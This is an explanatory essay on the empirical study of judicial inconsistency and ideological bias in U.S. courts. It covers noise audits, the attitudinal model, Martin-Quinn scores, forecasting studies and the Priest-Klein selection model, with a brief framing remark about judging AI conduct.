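# Inconsistency and ideological bias in judicial decisions: the evidence, and what it means for judging AI conduct

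## How judges are studied, and what bias and noise mean

Judicial inconsistency is the tendency of different judges, or of one judge at different times, to decide the same case differently. Ideological bias is a judge's tendency to favour outcomes that suit their politics. Both violate the principle that like cases should be decided alike, and researchers, mostly in the United States, have been measuring them for about a century. In 1932 criminologists in New Jersey compared trial judges who were assigned defendants by chance. The most severe judge imprisoned 57.7% of convicted defendants and the most lenient 33.6%, according to Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie's *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (2025). This research now also bears on how far to trust people, or language models, to judge the conduct of AI systems.

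### The courts

The federal courts have three levels, according to the Department of Justice's *Introduction To The Federal Court System*. A case normally starts in one of 94 district courts, the trial courts, which establish the facts and apply the law to them. The losing side can then appeal to one of 13 courts of appeals, which determine whether the trial court applied the law correctly, according to U.S. Courts' *Court Role and Structure*. A panel of three judges hears the appeal. Once a panel publishes a ruling on a legal issue, later panels of that court cannot overrule it, though the full court occasionally sits "en banc" to reconsider a panel's ruling. The Supreme Court is the highest level, and its nine justices choose their own cases. They take fewer than 1% of the appeals that reach them, typically where lower courts have reached conflicting answers.

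The President appoints the judges at all three levels, with the Senate's consent, and they may serve for life. Removing one takes impeachment by the House of Representatives and conviction by the Senate, and the House has impeached only fifteen federal judges in the country's history. A President who dislikes a ruling therefore has little hold over the judge who made it. (States run their own courts and pick judges by their own methods, elections among them.)

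Immigration courts stand outside this structure. They decide whether the government may deport someone, and so whether a person who fears persecution at home can have asylum. They are part of the Department of Justice, and the Attorney General appoints their judges, who are employees of the executive branch (Congressional Research Service, *Executive Office for Immigration Review Immigration Judge Staffing Issues*, 2026). Appeals go to a board within the same department. Satterthwaite stresses in *Key Trump Deportation Strategies* that the executive branch both employs the judge and brings the case, since lawyers from the Department of Homeland Security argue for deportation.

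As of early December 2026, it is disputed who can remove an immigration judge and for what reasons. Traditionally, the government had to show cause to remove a permanent immigration judge. In March 2026 the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' disputes, held that the Attorney General can remove them at will, and in May its *11 Terminated DOJ Immigration Judges Consolidation v. Department of Justice* (2026) applied that holding to eleven more. The full Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit agreed to review the March decision (Bloomberg Government, *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing*, 2026), with argument set for December 10 (Ricketts, *Quick Take*, 2026). On December 1, a federal district judge rejected the government's claim that the Constitution lets it fire immigration judges without regard to civil rights law or the First Amendment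 (Raw Story, *Trump's DOJ dealt a stinging blow as judge rejects 'sweeping' power claim*, 2026).

The dispute matters for research as well as for the judges. Satterthwaite, the United Nations special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, counts at least 130 immigration judges removed between January 2025 and June 2026. Asylum figures exist for 78 of them, and 68% of those had granted asylum more often than both the national average and the average of their own court. New judges have arrived over the same period, and the Executive Office for Immigration Review's *EOIR Announces 77 Immigration Judges and 5 Temporary Immigration Judges* (2026) put the total at nearly 700 in May. Asylum grant rates from 2024 and 2026 therefore describe rather different groups of judges, so the overall rate can change even if no judge changed their mind.

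### Formalism and realism

Formalists hold that law settles cases. Leiter (2010), in *Legal Formalism and Legal Realism*, states this more precisely as the claim that the legitimate legal reasons available to a judge justify exactly one outcome, either in all cases or in some range of them. Etchemendy (2021), in *Legal Realism and Legal Reality*, describes a similar view he calls Legal Orthodoxy, which holds that judges do not make law, the law has no gaps, and a judge can work out the answer to a legal question from legal materials alone. Chief Justice John Roberts's version, quoted in *An Exaggerated Demise*, compares judges to umpires, who apply the rules and do not make them.

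Realists reply that statutes have gaps and precedents conflict, so a judge can often find respectable legal support for either side. In the standard account, which the Institute for Advanced Study has set out, the American realists of the 1920s and 1930s argued that judges start from the result they prefer and work backwards to a legal justification. Judge Harry Edwards and Michael Livermore, whom *Law and Behavior* (2014) quotes, say several later theories share the realists' premise that law generally fails to constrain judges because it gives no clear answers. One of these theories is the attitudinal model, which holds that Supreme Court justices decide cases by applying their own policy preferences to the facts.

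Few people hold either picture in its pure form, and it isn't certain that many ever did. Tamanaha (2008), in *The Legal Formalists and the Legal Realists*, doubts the familiar story that nearly every lawyer around 1900 believed in mechanical deduction until the realists came along. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007), in *Blinking on the Bench*, propose a mixture in which judges make quick, intuitive judgments that are surprisingly accurate but sometimes wrong.

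The two views lead to different predictions, which is why the argument has become empirical. If law dictated a single outcome and judges always found it, replacing one judge with another would not change the outcome. Realists expect the replacement to matter, at least where the law is unclear. But a difference between judges does not by itself show that realists are right about the cause. Politics could produce it, and so could temperament, skill at reading evidence or the judge's mood that day.

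### Bias and noise

In statistics, bias is the average of the errors and noise is their variability, as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman explained to Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. This meaning of bias is narrower than the everyday one, which is prejudice. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, illustrate the difference between bias and noise with teams at a shooting arcade. A biased team's shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye, so anyone could guess where the next one will go, while a noisy team's shots are scattered.

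Suppose three judges independently sentence the same offender, and the correct sentence is four years. Judge A gives three years, Judge B six and Judge C nine. Their errors are −1, +2 and +5 years, which average +2, so as a group they are biased toward severity by two years. Their sentences also vary around their average of six years, by −3, 0 and +3.

The usual measure of total error is the mean squared error: square each error, then take the average. Here that is (1 + 4 + 25) / 3 = 10. It always splits exactly into two parts:

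mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias squared is 2² = 4. Noise squared is the average squared distance from the judges' mean, (9 + 0 + 9) / 3 = 6. The two add up to the mean squared error, 10. This identity holds because each error is the shared bias plus that judge's deviation from the group's mean. Squaring that sum produces a cross-term, which averages to zero because the deviations do.

Bias therefore adds as much to the mean squared error as an equal amount of noise. Slides from the National Academies show one set of estimates with a bias of 3.16 and no noise, and another with no bias and noise of 3.16; both have a mean squared error of about 10. Removing bias can also leave most of the error in place. If all three judges cut their sentences by two years, the bias would disappear, but the mean squared error would fall only from 10 to 6.

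All of this assumed that the correct sentence is known, but in court it seldom is. Nothing that happens later shows how many years an offender deserved. An appeals court may reverse a trial judge, but its decision is also a judgment by people who may be biased or noisy. Even rulings that rest on a prediction can be only partly checked, because the court learns whether a defendant released before trial comes back, but never what a detained defendant would have done.

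Noise is easier to measure than bias because measuring it doesn't require knowing the correct sentence. If the correct sentence in the example were six years, the judges would have no bias, and if it were nine, they would be too lenient by three years on average. The squared noise would be 6 in either case, because it depends only on how far the judges differ from one another. A researcher can therefore use the judges' sentences alone to show that the group is noisy, but not that the group as a whole is biased.

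The National Academies' slides divide noise into three kinds. Level noise is variation in judges' overall severity. Suppose three judges sentence the same long run of offenders. Judge A averages three years and Judges B and C average 7.5 years each, so the group averages six. Judge A's three-year sentence for this offender is then what one would expect from A.

Pattern noise is what remains after average severity is removed: judges respond differently to particular crimes and particular defendants. Judge B gave this offender 1.5 years less than B's average, and Judge C gave 1.5 years more than C's. Something in the file moved them in opposite directions. B and C are equally severe on average, so a comparison of their averages would find no difference between them, and yet this offender's sentence depends by three years on which of them has the case. With these numbers, squared level noise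 is 4.5 and squared pattern noise is 1.5, which together make the 6 found above. (A single case won't always divide so neatly. Over a full set of cases that every judge has decided, the squares do add up.)

Occasion noise is variation within one judge. Judge C might have given the same offender eight or ten years on a different day. If so, part of what looks like C's settled reaction to this kind of defendant comes from when C happened to read the file. To separate the settled reaction from the effect of timing, researchers need the same judge to decide the same case more than once. The slides rank pattern noise as the largest of the three kinds of noise.

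Ideological bias in individual judges can produce noise across a court. If half the judges lean left and half lean right, to the same degree, their leanings cancel out on average, but the outcome of a case still depends on which judge is assigned. If every judge leans the same way, the assignment no longer matters, and comparing the judges with one another will not reveal the bias.

### Three ways to study judges

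The most direct method is to give many judges the same file and have each decide it alone, which Kahneman and his colleagues call a noise audit. The New Jersey criminologists of 1932 described an early experiment of this kind outside the courts. More than a hundred mathematics teachers graded the same exam, and their scores ranged from 28 to 92, a spread that had to come from the graders. With several files, researchers can also separate level noise from pattern noise, and audits of judges have found a lot of both. These studies are less realistic than actual cases because the judges work from a short written file, without seeing witnesses or hearing lawyers, and their decisions send nobody to prison. Judges who know they are in a study may also take more or less care than usual.

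Studies that use random assignment avoid that artificiality because the cases are real. If a court assigns cases by chance, each judge receives a similar mix, and a persistent difference in their average outcomes must come from the judges. The comparison of New Jersey judges relied on this reasoning. The method needs enough cases, because chance alone can shift a judge's average in a small sample. For example, a judge who detains half of all defendants in the long run will often have a detention rate seven percentage points above or below that over 50 cases.

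The method also needs cases to be assigned to judges at random. Chyn and colleagues warn that this condition fails if certain judges sit at particular times of day or specialise in particular kinds of case. Where one group of judges takes felonies and another takes misdemeanours, the researcher has to compare judges within each group. U.S. Courts' guide for reporters describes assignment in the federal courts as random, but Macfarlane (2024) points out that litigants have no right to a random draw. Some have been able to pick a judge by choosing where to file. In March 2024 the federal judiciary's policy-making body called for judges to be drawn at random from the whole district in civil suits that seek to block or compel government action, according to U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024).

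Even when cases are assigned perfectly at random, the data show little beyond each judge's averages, because each case goes to one judge and nobody sees what a second judge would have done with it. Two judges who each grant half their asylum claims might agree on every claim or on none. If their grant rates differ, the gap sets a minimum on how often they would disagree. Such data therefore show level noise clearly but mostly hide pattern noise. This also matters to economists who use differences between judges or other officials to estimate the effects of decisions, such as what detention before trial does to a defendant. Chyn and colleagues count at least 136 such studies. In its strict form, the method assumes that a harsher judge would detain everyone a more lenient judge would detain. This means assuming that pattern noise never leads the more lenient judge to detain someone the harsher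 judge would release.

A third method is to compare votes within panels. Three judges on a court of appeals read the same briefs and hear the same argument in the same real case, so if a Democratic appointee and a Republican appointee vote differently, the facts of the case cannot explain the difference. Researchers can also test whether a judge votes differently when the colleagues change. But panel members talk to each other before they vote, and dissenting takes work, so a judge who disagrees may join a unanimous ruling rather than write an opinion. Panel votes are therefore a poor guide to what each judge would have done alone. Courts of appeals also do not always assign judges to panels strictly at random. At the Supreme Court, the same justices normally hear every case, which makes their votes easier to compare. But the justices choose their cases, often because other courts have already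 disagreed, so we can learn little from their votes about how judges behave when the law is clear.

### When disagreement is not error

None of these methods can distinguish a mistake from a permissible difference of opinion. On the strictest formalist view, the law justifies only one outcome in every case, so when two judges disagree, at least one has made an error. But Leiter's definition also allows for a formalist who claims this for only some cases, and in the rest the law may leave a range of acceptable answers. If a statute allows between two and ten years for the offence in the example, then three, six and nine years are all lawful sentences. The offender who got nine years can still complain that the length depended on which judge heard the case. That is a complaint about unequal treatment, and it stands even if no judge broke a rule.

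A simple model in Chyn and colleagues' guide shows how two careful judges can reach different decisions on the same facts. A judge deciding on detention before trial estimates the probability that the defendant will commit a crime or fail to appear if released, and detains if that probability exceeds a threshold. The threshold is b / (a + b + c), where a is how bad the judge thinks it is to release someone who then commits a crime or fails to appear, b is how bad it is to detain someone who would have done neither, and c is how good it is to detain someone who would have done either. If c is zero, a judge who thinks the two mistakes equally bad has a threshold of one half, and a judge who thinks a wrongful release three times as bad as a wrongful detention has a threshold of one quarter. If both estimate a 40% probability for the same defendant, the first releases the defendant and the second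 detains them.

Both judges have read the evidence correctly, but they weigh liberty and safety differently. Unless the law sets the weights, calling one of them wrong requires a moral argument that the data don't provide. Two judges can also share a threshold for detention and still disagree because one of them overlooked a prior conviction in the file. Records of who was detained and who was released don't distinguish this error from a difference in values.

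## The view that justices vote their political preferences

The attitudinal model, developed by the political scientists Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth, is a bold version of the realists' argument, but they make the full claim only for the U.S. Supreme Court. They illustrate it with two justices who served together for nearly twenty years. William Rehnquist, they write, "votes the way he does because he is extremely conservative", and Thurgood Marshall voted as he did because he was extremely liberal. In their view, precedent and the text of the law explain very little of the difference in the two justices' votes. According to *Attitudes About Attitudes*, an essay on their work, law professors believe that law constrains the Court, and most political scientists do not.

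The suspicion that justices vote their political preferences predates the attitudinal model. In the early 1920s the law professor Thomas Reed Powell wrote about how justices' policy preferences affected their rulings on minimum wages. In the 1940s the political scientist C. Herman Pritchett added quantitative evidence by tabulating which justices dissented together. Glendon Schubert's *The Judicial Mind* (1965) applied statistical scaling to the votes and found two main scales, political and economic liberalism. Schubert drew on psychology and treated a vote as a response to a stimulus, while David Rohde and Spaeth in 1976 treated it as a choice by someone with policy goals. Segal and Spaeth then gave the model its standard form in *The Supreme Court and the Attitudinal Model* (1993) and a 2002 successor. They debated the second book with their critics in a symposium in the newsletter *Law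 and Courts*, in the issue that opens with Wahlbeck (2003), *A Letter from the Section Chair*.

### How the model works

The model places justices and cases on one line that runs from liberal to conservative. In police search cases, the position of each search depends on facts that make it more or less intrusive. Searching a home, for example, is more intrusive than searching a car. Each justice's position is the most intrusive search they would tolerate.

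Suppose searches are rated from 0 to 10 for intrusiveness, and three justices uphold searches rated up to 3, 5 and 8. If a search is rated 4, the first justice votes against the police and the other two uphold it. If it is rated 6, the middle justice also votes against the police, and they lose. At 9, even the most conservative of the three votes against the police. So a conservative justice can cast many liberal votes without contradicting the model.

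The facts of the cases explain much of how the justices vote here, as Herbert Kritzer points out in the symposium. A lawyer would say that justices protect a home more than a car because the law requires it. Segal and Spaeth decline to call such facts legal factors, because their effect on votes could just as well reflect what the justice cares about. Much of the later argument returns to this point.

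Lee Epstein's introduction to the symposium lists the conditions that free judges to vote their political preferences. They must have no political or electoral accountability and no ambition for higher office, and they must sit on a court of last resort that controls its own agenda. A justice with life tenure has little to fear from the President or the voters, has no higher judicial post to seek, and cannot be reversed by another court. Because the justices choose their cases, they can pass over those that law clearly settles and take those in which both sides have respectable arguments. Congress could still undo some rulings by passing a new statute, but Segal and Spaeth tested whether that threat changes votes and found that it did not.

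Judges on other American courts do not meet all of these conditions, so Segal and Spaeth do not apply the model to them in full. The model also covers only the vote on who wins. James Spriggs objects that justices care most about the legal rule in the opinion, because other courts and officials have to follow it. Two justices who vote for the same side may want very different rules. Segal and Spaeth agree that the opinion is the core of the Court's policymaking, but they reply that a model is meant to simplify and that researchers have found that the ideology of opinions closely tracks the votes.

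### Measuring attitudes without counting votes

A test of the model would be circular if researchers called a justice conservative because of conservative votes and then used that conservatism to explain the same votes. No voting record could count against the model. Segal and Cover (1989), in *Ideological Values and the Votes of U.S. Supreme Court Justices*, avoided this problem by using evidence from before the justices joined the Court.

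Segal and Cover collected the editorials that two left-leaning newspapers (*The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*) and two right-leaning ones (the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune*) published about each nominee before the Senate's confirmation vote. They coded what the editorials said about the nominee's views, counting support for the rights of criminal defendants, for example, as liberal. Scores could range from −1 for a nominee the editorials unanimously called conservative to +1 for one they unanimously called liberal.

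For the 18 justices from Earl Warren, who joined in 1953, to Anthony Kennedy, the scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the share of civil liberties cases in which each justice took the liberal side. A linear fit based on the scores therefore accounts for 64% of the variation among the justices (0.80 squared). Segal (2017), in *All Relationships Dissipate Except This*, compares this with the typical correlation between attitudes and behaviour in psychology, about 0.3, which would account for only 9%. The comparison slightly favours the model, because a justice's record averages votes over a whole career, and averages are easier to predict than single acts.

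Segal, Epstein and colleagues (1994), in *Ideological Values and the Votes of Justices Revisited*, added more justices and published the equation of the line for those whom Presidents Eisenhower to George H. W. Bush appointed:

liberal share of civil liberties votes = 51.03 + 25.2 × score

Clarence Thomas had a score of −0.68, so the equation predicts that 33.9% of his votes would be liberal, and 25.6% were. The prediction for David Souter was within a percentage point. Warren Burger and Harry Blackmun, both Nixon appointees, had the same score, −0.77, and the equation predicts about 32% for each. But Burger voted liberal 29.6% of the time and Blackmun 51.5%.

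The scores worked much less well for the eleven justices whom Roosevelt and Truman appointed. William Douglas voted liberal in 88.4% of civil liberties cases, against a predicted 54.2%, and Robert Jackson in 40.4%, against a predicted 65.8%. Segal and colleagues suspect the measure is at fault, because newspapers in those years averaged less than one editorial each per nominee, mostly about economics and the New Deal and hardly ever about civil liberties. Without Douglas and Jackson, the correlation rises from 0.46 to 0.72, but dropping the two worst misses out of eleven would improve almost any correlation.

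| Justices | Votes | Correlation with editorial scores | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roosevelt and Truman appointees | Civil liberties | 0.46 | Segal and colleagues |
| Roosevelt and Truman appointees | Economics | 0.39 | Segal and colleagues |
| Eisenhower to Bush appointees | Civil liberties | 0.80 | Segal and colleagues |
| Eisenhower to Bush appointees | Economics | 0.62 | Segal and colleagues |
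| Eight justices of the Roberts Court, before the 2016 term | All cases | 0.94 | Segal |

Howard Gillman, the sharpest critic in the symposium, complained that the 2002 book's main evidence came only from civil liberties cases, where one would expect ideology to matter most. In response, Segal and Spaeth reran the analysis on all the Court's decisions since 1953, and the correlation fell from 0.758 to 0.757.

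That reply was effective, but a pooled figure can hide areas where the scores predict poorly. Other researchers compared the editorial scores with the records of 29 justices and found correlations of 0.60 for civil liberties, 0.43 for economics and 0.33 for federalism, the division of power between Washington and the states. Gillman also pointed to the book's own figures on federal agencies. With four exceptions, the Rehnquist Court justices who took part in enough of these cases backed the agency at least half the time, whether its action was liberal or conservative. Epstein and Mershon (1996), in *Measuring Political Preferences*, advise using the scores only for what their developers intended, a justice's overall record in civil liberties cases. Cameron and Park, in *How Will They Vote?*, later combined the editorials with a scale built for elected politicians and predicted nominees' votes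 much better than earlier measures did, both overall and across issues.

The correlation of 0.94 for the Roberts Court is very high, but it comes from only eight people. Segal offers several possible reasons for the rise. Justices may have become more ideological, and presidents may have become more careful to choose nominees who share their views. Newspapers also now publish many more editorials about each nominee, and interest groups supply more information. Better editorials would raise the correlation even if justices behaved no differently.

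### What makes a vote conservative

All of these correlations depend on coders labelling each vote liberal or conservative, and the label can depend on which issue the coder picks. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court held that the federal government could enforce its marijuana ban against people who used home-grown marijuana as medicine, even though California allowed it. If the coder treats the case as one about federalism, the liberal position is to uphold federal power, and the attitudinal model gets seven of the nine votes right, according to the blog post *Revisiting the Supreme Court and the Attitudinal Model* by Lawyers, Guns & Money. If the coder treats it as one about the strict enforcement of drug laws, the liberal position is to side with the patients, and the model arguably gets seven of the nine wrong.

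*Bush v. Gore*, which ended the Florida recount in the 2000 presidential election, raises the same difficulty. The ruling helped the Republican candidate but rested on a broad reading of the right to equal protection, normally a liberal cause. Spaeth, whose database most researchers use, coded it as conservative. Gillman thought it unwise for Spaeth, the model's leading advocate, to label votes after learning how each justice had voted. He reports that when Spaeth was asked at a 2003 meeting what rule he followed for cases that could be coded either way, Spaeth said that there was none and that the choice was "ad hoc".

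Segal and Spaeth replied that checks of the coding had found 98.6% agreement for the Warren Court and 99.5% for the Burger Court, and that anyone who dislikes a label can change it. Agreement this high shows that coders apply the conventions consistently, but the conventions themselves could be wrong. Even so, a few disputed labels could not produce a correlation of 0.76 over half a century of votes. The objection is stronger in an area such as federalism, where a ruling for the states can help liberals in one case and conservatives in the next, and where the editorial scores already fit the votes poorly.

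### Justices who move

One way around the problem is to avoid labelling votes as liberal or conservative. In *Dynamic Ideal Point Estimation via Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Martin and Quinn (2002) recorded only whether each justice voted to reverse or affirm the lower court. From these votes they estimated a position for each of the 29 justices who served between 1953 and 1999.

In their model, a case offers a choice between two policies on the line. The Court gets policy s if it affirms and policy r if it reverses. A justice whose ideal point is θ (theta) dislikes each policy by the square of its distance from θ. The advantage of reversing is therefore

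(θ − s)² − (θ − r)² = (s² − r²) + 2(r − s)θ

The θ² terms cancel, so the advantage is just a + bθ, where a = s² − r² and b = 2(r − s). Martin and Quinn then add a random term, with a standard normal distribution, for everything else that might affect the vote. The justice votes to reverse if the total is above zero, which happens with probability

P(reverse) = Φ(a + bθ)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

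Suppose that higher values of θ are more conservative and that reversing is the conservative outcome, with a = 0.2 and b = 1. A liberal justice at θ = −1.5 votes to reverse with probability Φ(−1.3), about 10%. For a conservative justice at θ = 1, the probability is Φ(1.2), about 88%. A justice at θ = −0.2, halfway between the two policies, is equally likely to vote either way. If b were 0, every justice would have the same probability of voting to reverse, 58%, and we could learn nothing about their ideology from the case. If reversing were the liberal outcome, b would be negative.

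The researchers do not need to know the sign of b in advance, or decide whether *Raich* was about federalism or drugs, because the estimate depends on which justices vote together across many cases. They only have to fix which end of the line is which, by starting a few well-known justices on the expected side (Douglas on the left, Rehnquist on the right).

These scores summarise votes, so using them to show that political attitudes cause the votes is again circular. The scores would look the same if the justices were divided along the same lines by how they read the Constitution. Martin and Quinn note that the positions could include strategic behaviour as well as sincere preference. The editorial scores are cruder, but they are better evidence of cause because they predate the votes.

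The other advance is that θ can change over time. The model draws each justice's position in a term from a normal distribution centred on their position in the term before, usually with a variance of 0.1, which allows gradual movement but makes sudden leaps unlikely. Blackmun moved furthest, from well right of centre to one of the most liberal positions on the Court, which helps explain why a score from his confirmation in 1970 predicted his career so badly. Marshall also moved left, while Thomas moved right. Even an accurate measure of a justice's politics at confirmation can therefore become outdated.

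The model that lets justices' positions drift over time correctly classifies 76% of the votes, against 74% for the model that keeps them fixed. Always guessing "reverse" would have got 63% right. However, the 76% is for the same votes that Martin and Quinn used to fit the model, and those votes exclude unanimous cases. They release updated estimates of the justices' positions, known as Martin-Quinn scores, every year.

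### Predicting a term in advance

Forecasting future cases is a harder test than explaining old ones. In *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*, Martin, Quinn and colleagues (2004) tried to predict every case of the term that began in October 2002, once with a statistical model and once with legal experts. They posted the predictions online before the Court heard argument.

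The model used six facts about each case and nothing from the legal arguments. The six facts were which court the case came from, the area of law, the kind of party appealing, the kind of party on the other side, whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative, and whether the appeal challenged a law or practice as unconstitutional. The researchers used the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided to build a decision tree for each justice, a series of simple questions that ends in a predicted vote.

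Of the 83 experts, 71 were academics and 12 were appellate lawyers, and 38 had clerked for a justice. Each predicted one or more cases in their own field and could read whatever they liked.

| | Case outcomes correct | Individual votes correct |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| Experts | 59.1% | 67.9% |

The experts predicted votes slightly better than the model but outcomes much worse, largely because of Sandra Day O'Connor, who often held the deciding vote. They predicted her votes less accurately than any other justice's, and much less accurately than the model did. A wrong guess about her vote often changes the predicted winner, which a wrong guess about a justice at either end of the Court seldom does.

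O'Connor's decision tree also shows how crude the model was. It predicted that she would vote to reverse whenever the lower court's ruling was liberal. In 2003 the Court decided two cases about affirmative action at the University of Michigan, one on law school admissions and one on undergraduate admissions. The cases were identical on the six facts, so the model predicted that she would vote to reverse in both. The prediction was right for undergraduate admissions but wrong for the law school, because she saw a difference between the two programmes that the six facts did not capture.

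Martin and colleagues say that they were not testing the attitudinal model against legal explanations of the justices' votes. Their statistical model used a political variable, the direction of the lower court's ruling, in almost every justice's tree. But the experts also considered politics, and most said that the justices' ideologies were important to their forecasts. They were most accurate on the most ideological justices, as one would expect if the attitudinal model were right. The experts did better than the statistical model on technical questions of court procedure. In one such case, all three experts correctly predicted a 9–0 decision to affirm, while the statistical model predicted a 5–4 reversal.

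The result is therefore good evidence that a few crude facts about a case are very useful for predicting who will win, but weaker evidence about why that side wins. It also covers only 68 cases from one term, and Martin and colleagues warn that another term or group of experts might produce a different result.

### Do dissenters come to accept precedent?

Segal and Spaeth's most direct challenge to the role of law is a test of precedent. Justices' adherence to a precedent is weak evidence that it constrains them, because many of them agreed with the ruling in the first place. *Majority Rule or Minority Will* (Spaeth and Segal 1999) therefore examines how justices who dissented when the Court set a precedent voted when the same issue came back. If precedent constrains justices, at least some of these dissenters should follow it in the later cases.

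In a first version of the test, published in 1996, justices who had dissented from a precedent kept to their dissenting view in 90.8% of 346 later votes. The book extended the test across the Court's whole history and found that precedent had a small influence, mainly in the least important cases.

This is strong evidence against the idea that justices routinely set aside their own views out of respect for earlier rulings. But the sample overrepresents justices who are unlikely to defer, because it includes only those who disagreed strongly enough to dissent, on issues contentious enough to reach the Court again. When everyone accepts a precedent, people settle their disputes or lower courts apply the rule, so no new vote appears in the data.

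Precedent might also influence justices in a way the test would miss. Knight and Epstein (1996), in *The Norm of Stare Decisis*, suggest that justices know they are expected to respect precedent, so they moderate the rule they propose to get as close as possible to the one they want. A justice could do this without changing which side they vote for. *The U.S. Supreme Court's Incorporation and Interpretation of Precedent* reports that the Court's past treatment of a precedent appears to influence whether it later treats that precedent harshly, another effect that the attitudinal model does not predict.

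A deeper problem is that steady dissent need not be political. A justice who sincerely believes the Constitution protects gun ownership, for example, has a legal reason to keep voting that way after losing. Gillman accepts that ideology often shapes how justices understand the law, but says this is very different from justices pretending to hold legal views in order to help a favoured party. Voting data look much the same in both cases. Segal and Spaeth reply that people are good at convincing themselves the law supports what they already want. They take no position on whether the justices are sincere, because they see no way to test it.

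Part of the view that justices vote their political preferences may be testable. Kritzer and Mark Richards argue that the Court's leading decisions change which facts matter to the justices afterwards. In search cases, they found that the lower court's view on probable cause had no measurable effect on votes before the Court relaxed its rules in 1983–84, and a clear effect afterwards. The overall change remained when they looked only at justices who were on the Court at that time. Segal and Spaeth answer that a conservative Court had become more conservative, partly because O'Connor joined in 1981. They propose a cleaner test, using justices who opposed a new legal rule. The facts that the rule makes relevant should not affect those justices' votes before the Court adopts it. If the same facts begin to affect their votes afterwards, the law has changed their votes in a way their politics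 would not.

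## The view that law settles most cases

Legalists believe that statutes, precedent and legal reasoning settle most cases whoever the judge is. They don't have to deny that Supreme Court justices' votes track their politics. Their complaint is that the evidence comes from a few dozen hard cases a year and says little about judging in general. Some researchers have also extended the attitudinal model to lower courts. Judge Harry Edwards, who sat on the federal appeals court in Washington, accuses such researchers of portraying judges as "knee-jerk ideologues", according to Fischman and Law (2009), in *What Is Judicial Ideology, and How Should We Measure It?*

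### Disputes that never reach a judge

When the law is clear, people mostly obey it, settle or drop their claims, so the disputes that judges decide are a skewed sample. George Priest and Benjamin Klein modeled this selection effect in 1984. *The Intersection of Judicial Attitudes and Litigant Selection Theories* (Yates and Coggins, 2009) compares their model with the attitudinal model.

A small example shows how it works. Suppose a plaintiff claims $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $10,000. The plaintiff's lawyer puts the chance of winning at p, so the plaintiff expects a trial to bring in 100,000p − 10,000 and will accept any settlement above that. The defendant's lawyer puts the plaintiff's chance at q, so the defendant expects a trial to cost 100,000q + 10,000 and will pay anything below that. They can make a deal unless the plaintiff's minimum is higher than the defendant's maximum,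 which happens only if

p − q > 0.2

A case generally goes to trial if the gap between the two estimates, multiplied by the amount at stake, exceeds the combined cost of the trial.

Now suppose each case has a strength from 0 to 100, and the court finds for the plaintiff whenever the strength is above 50. Each lawyer estimates the strength with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 10. If the true strength is 80, the plaintiff's lawyer might estimate it at 85 and the defendant's lawyer at 75. Both then think the plaintiff is more than 99% likely to win, and they settle for between about $90,000 and $109,000. If the true strength is 50, the lawyers might again differ by ten points, with estimates of 55 and 45, but now the plaintiff's lawyer puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at 69% and the defendant's lawyer puts it at 31%. The plaintiff wants at least $59,000 and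 the defendant will pay at most $41,000, so they go to trial.

Trials therefore cluster around the court's threshold, and plaintiffs win about half of them. Suppose the court becomes friendlier to plaintiffs and lowers its threshold to 30. The plaintiff would now almost certainly win the case rated 50, so it settles. Cases rated around 30 go to trial instead, and plaintiffs still win about half. Priest and Klein write that "the parties will act themselves to neutralize judicial bias."

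This helps the legalists' argument, because researchers who study decided cases are studying the ones where law is least decisive. The effect should be even stronger at the Supreme Court, since a party must keep litigating through two lower courts and the justices then take only a few cases.

But the same model also supports the realists. Priest and Klein let the lawyers base their estimates on precedent or on the known bias of the judge or jury, and the model works the same way in both cases. When the court in the example lowered its threshold, defendants began paying to settle every case rated between 30 and 50, and this change would not appear in any trial record. Widespread settlement proves that lawyers can predict what courts will do, but not that they base their predictions on the law.

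The prediction of a 50% success rate also fails at the Supreme Court, which reverses or vacates about 70% of the decisions it reviews, according to City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute. The justices, like litigants, choose which cases to pursue, and they often take a case because they suspect the lower court got it wrong. Yates and Coggins combine selection and ideology in one explanation, in which litigants drop the appeals whose outcome they can predict from the justices' politics and keep those that involve novel questions, complicated facts or issues with no obvious left-right divide.

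### Agreement on the Supreme Court

If justices voted only on their political preferences, and everyone knew what these were, the cases most worth litigating would be those close to the middle justice's position. Most of them should split 5–4. Few did in the term that ended in summer 2026. The table is based on the 57 argued cases with written opinions in Supreme Court Report's *October Term 2025*.

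| Vote | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No dissent | 25 | 44% |
| 8–1 or 7–2 | 9 | 16% |
| 6–3, Republican appointees against Democratic appointees | 13 | 23% |
| 6–3, other line-ups | 3 | 5% |
| 5–4 | 7 | 12% |

Fritze's *How the Supreme Court expanded Trump's power* gives the same counts of unanimous and ideologically split decisions, and reports that an average of 45% of decisions were unanimous over the past 20 years. The share of ideological splits varies more. It was about 9% in the previous term and averaged about 14% over the 2020 to 2024 terms, according to SCOTUSblog.

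Justice Neil Gorsuch, quoted in KION (2026), thinks the share of unanimous decisions is impressive because lower courts had disagreed about these cases. The nine justices, appointed by five different presidents, still agree on about 40% of them. He has a point, because in those decisions the justices agreed across political lines on legal questions hard enough to divide other judges.

However, unanimity is weaker evidence for law than it looks. In the attitudinal model, even the most conservative justice votes against the police if a search is intrusive enough, so the justices can agree without relying on legal reasoning. In *The Behavior of Federal Judges*, Epstein, Landes and Posner (2013) asked how a Court that was ideologically divided throughout the period they studied could be unanimous in more than 30% of its cases. They concluded that an extreme version of realism is wrong and gave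 three reasons for the agreement: the justices' commitment to law, the low ideological stakes of many cases, and a mild aversion to effort that makes justices reluctant to write dissents. Only the first of these supports legalism. They still found that ideology influences votes in a variety of cases, more strongly in divided ones, and that its influence has been growing.

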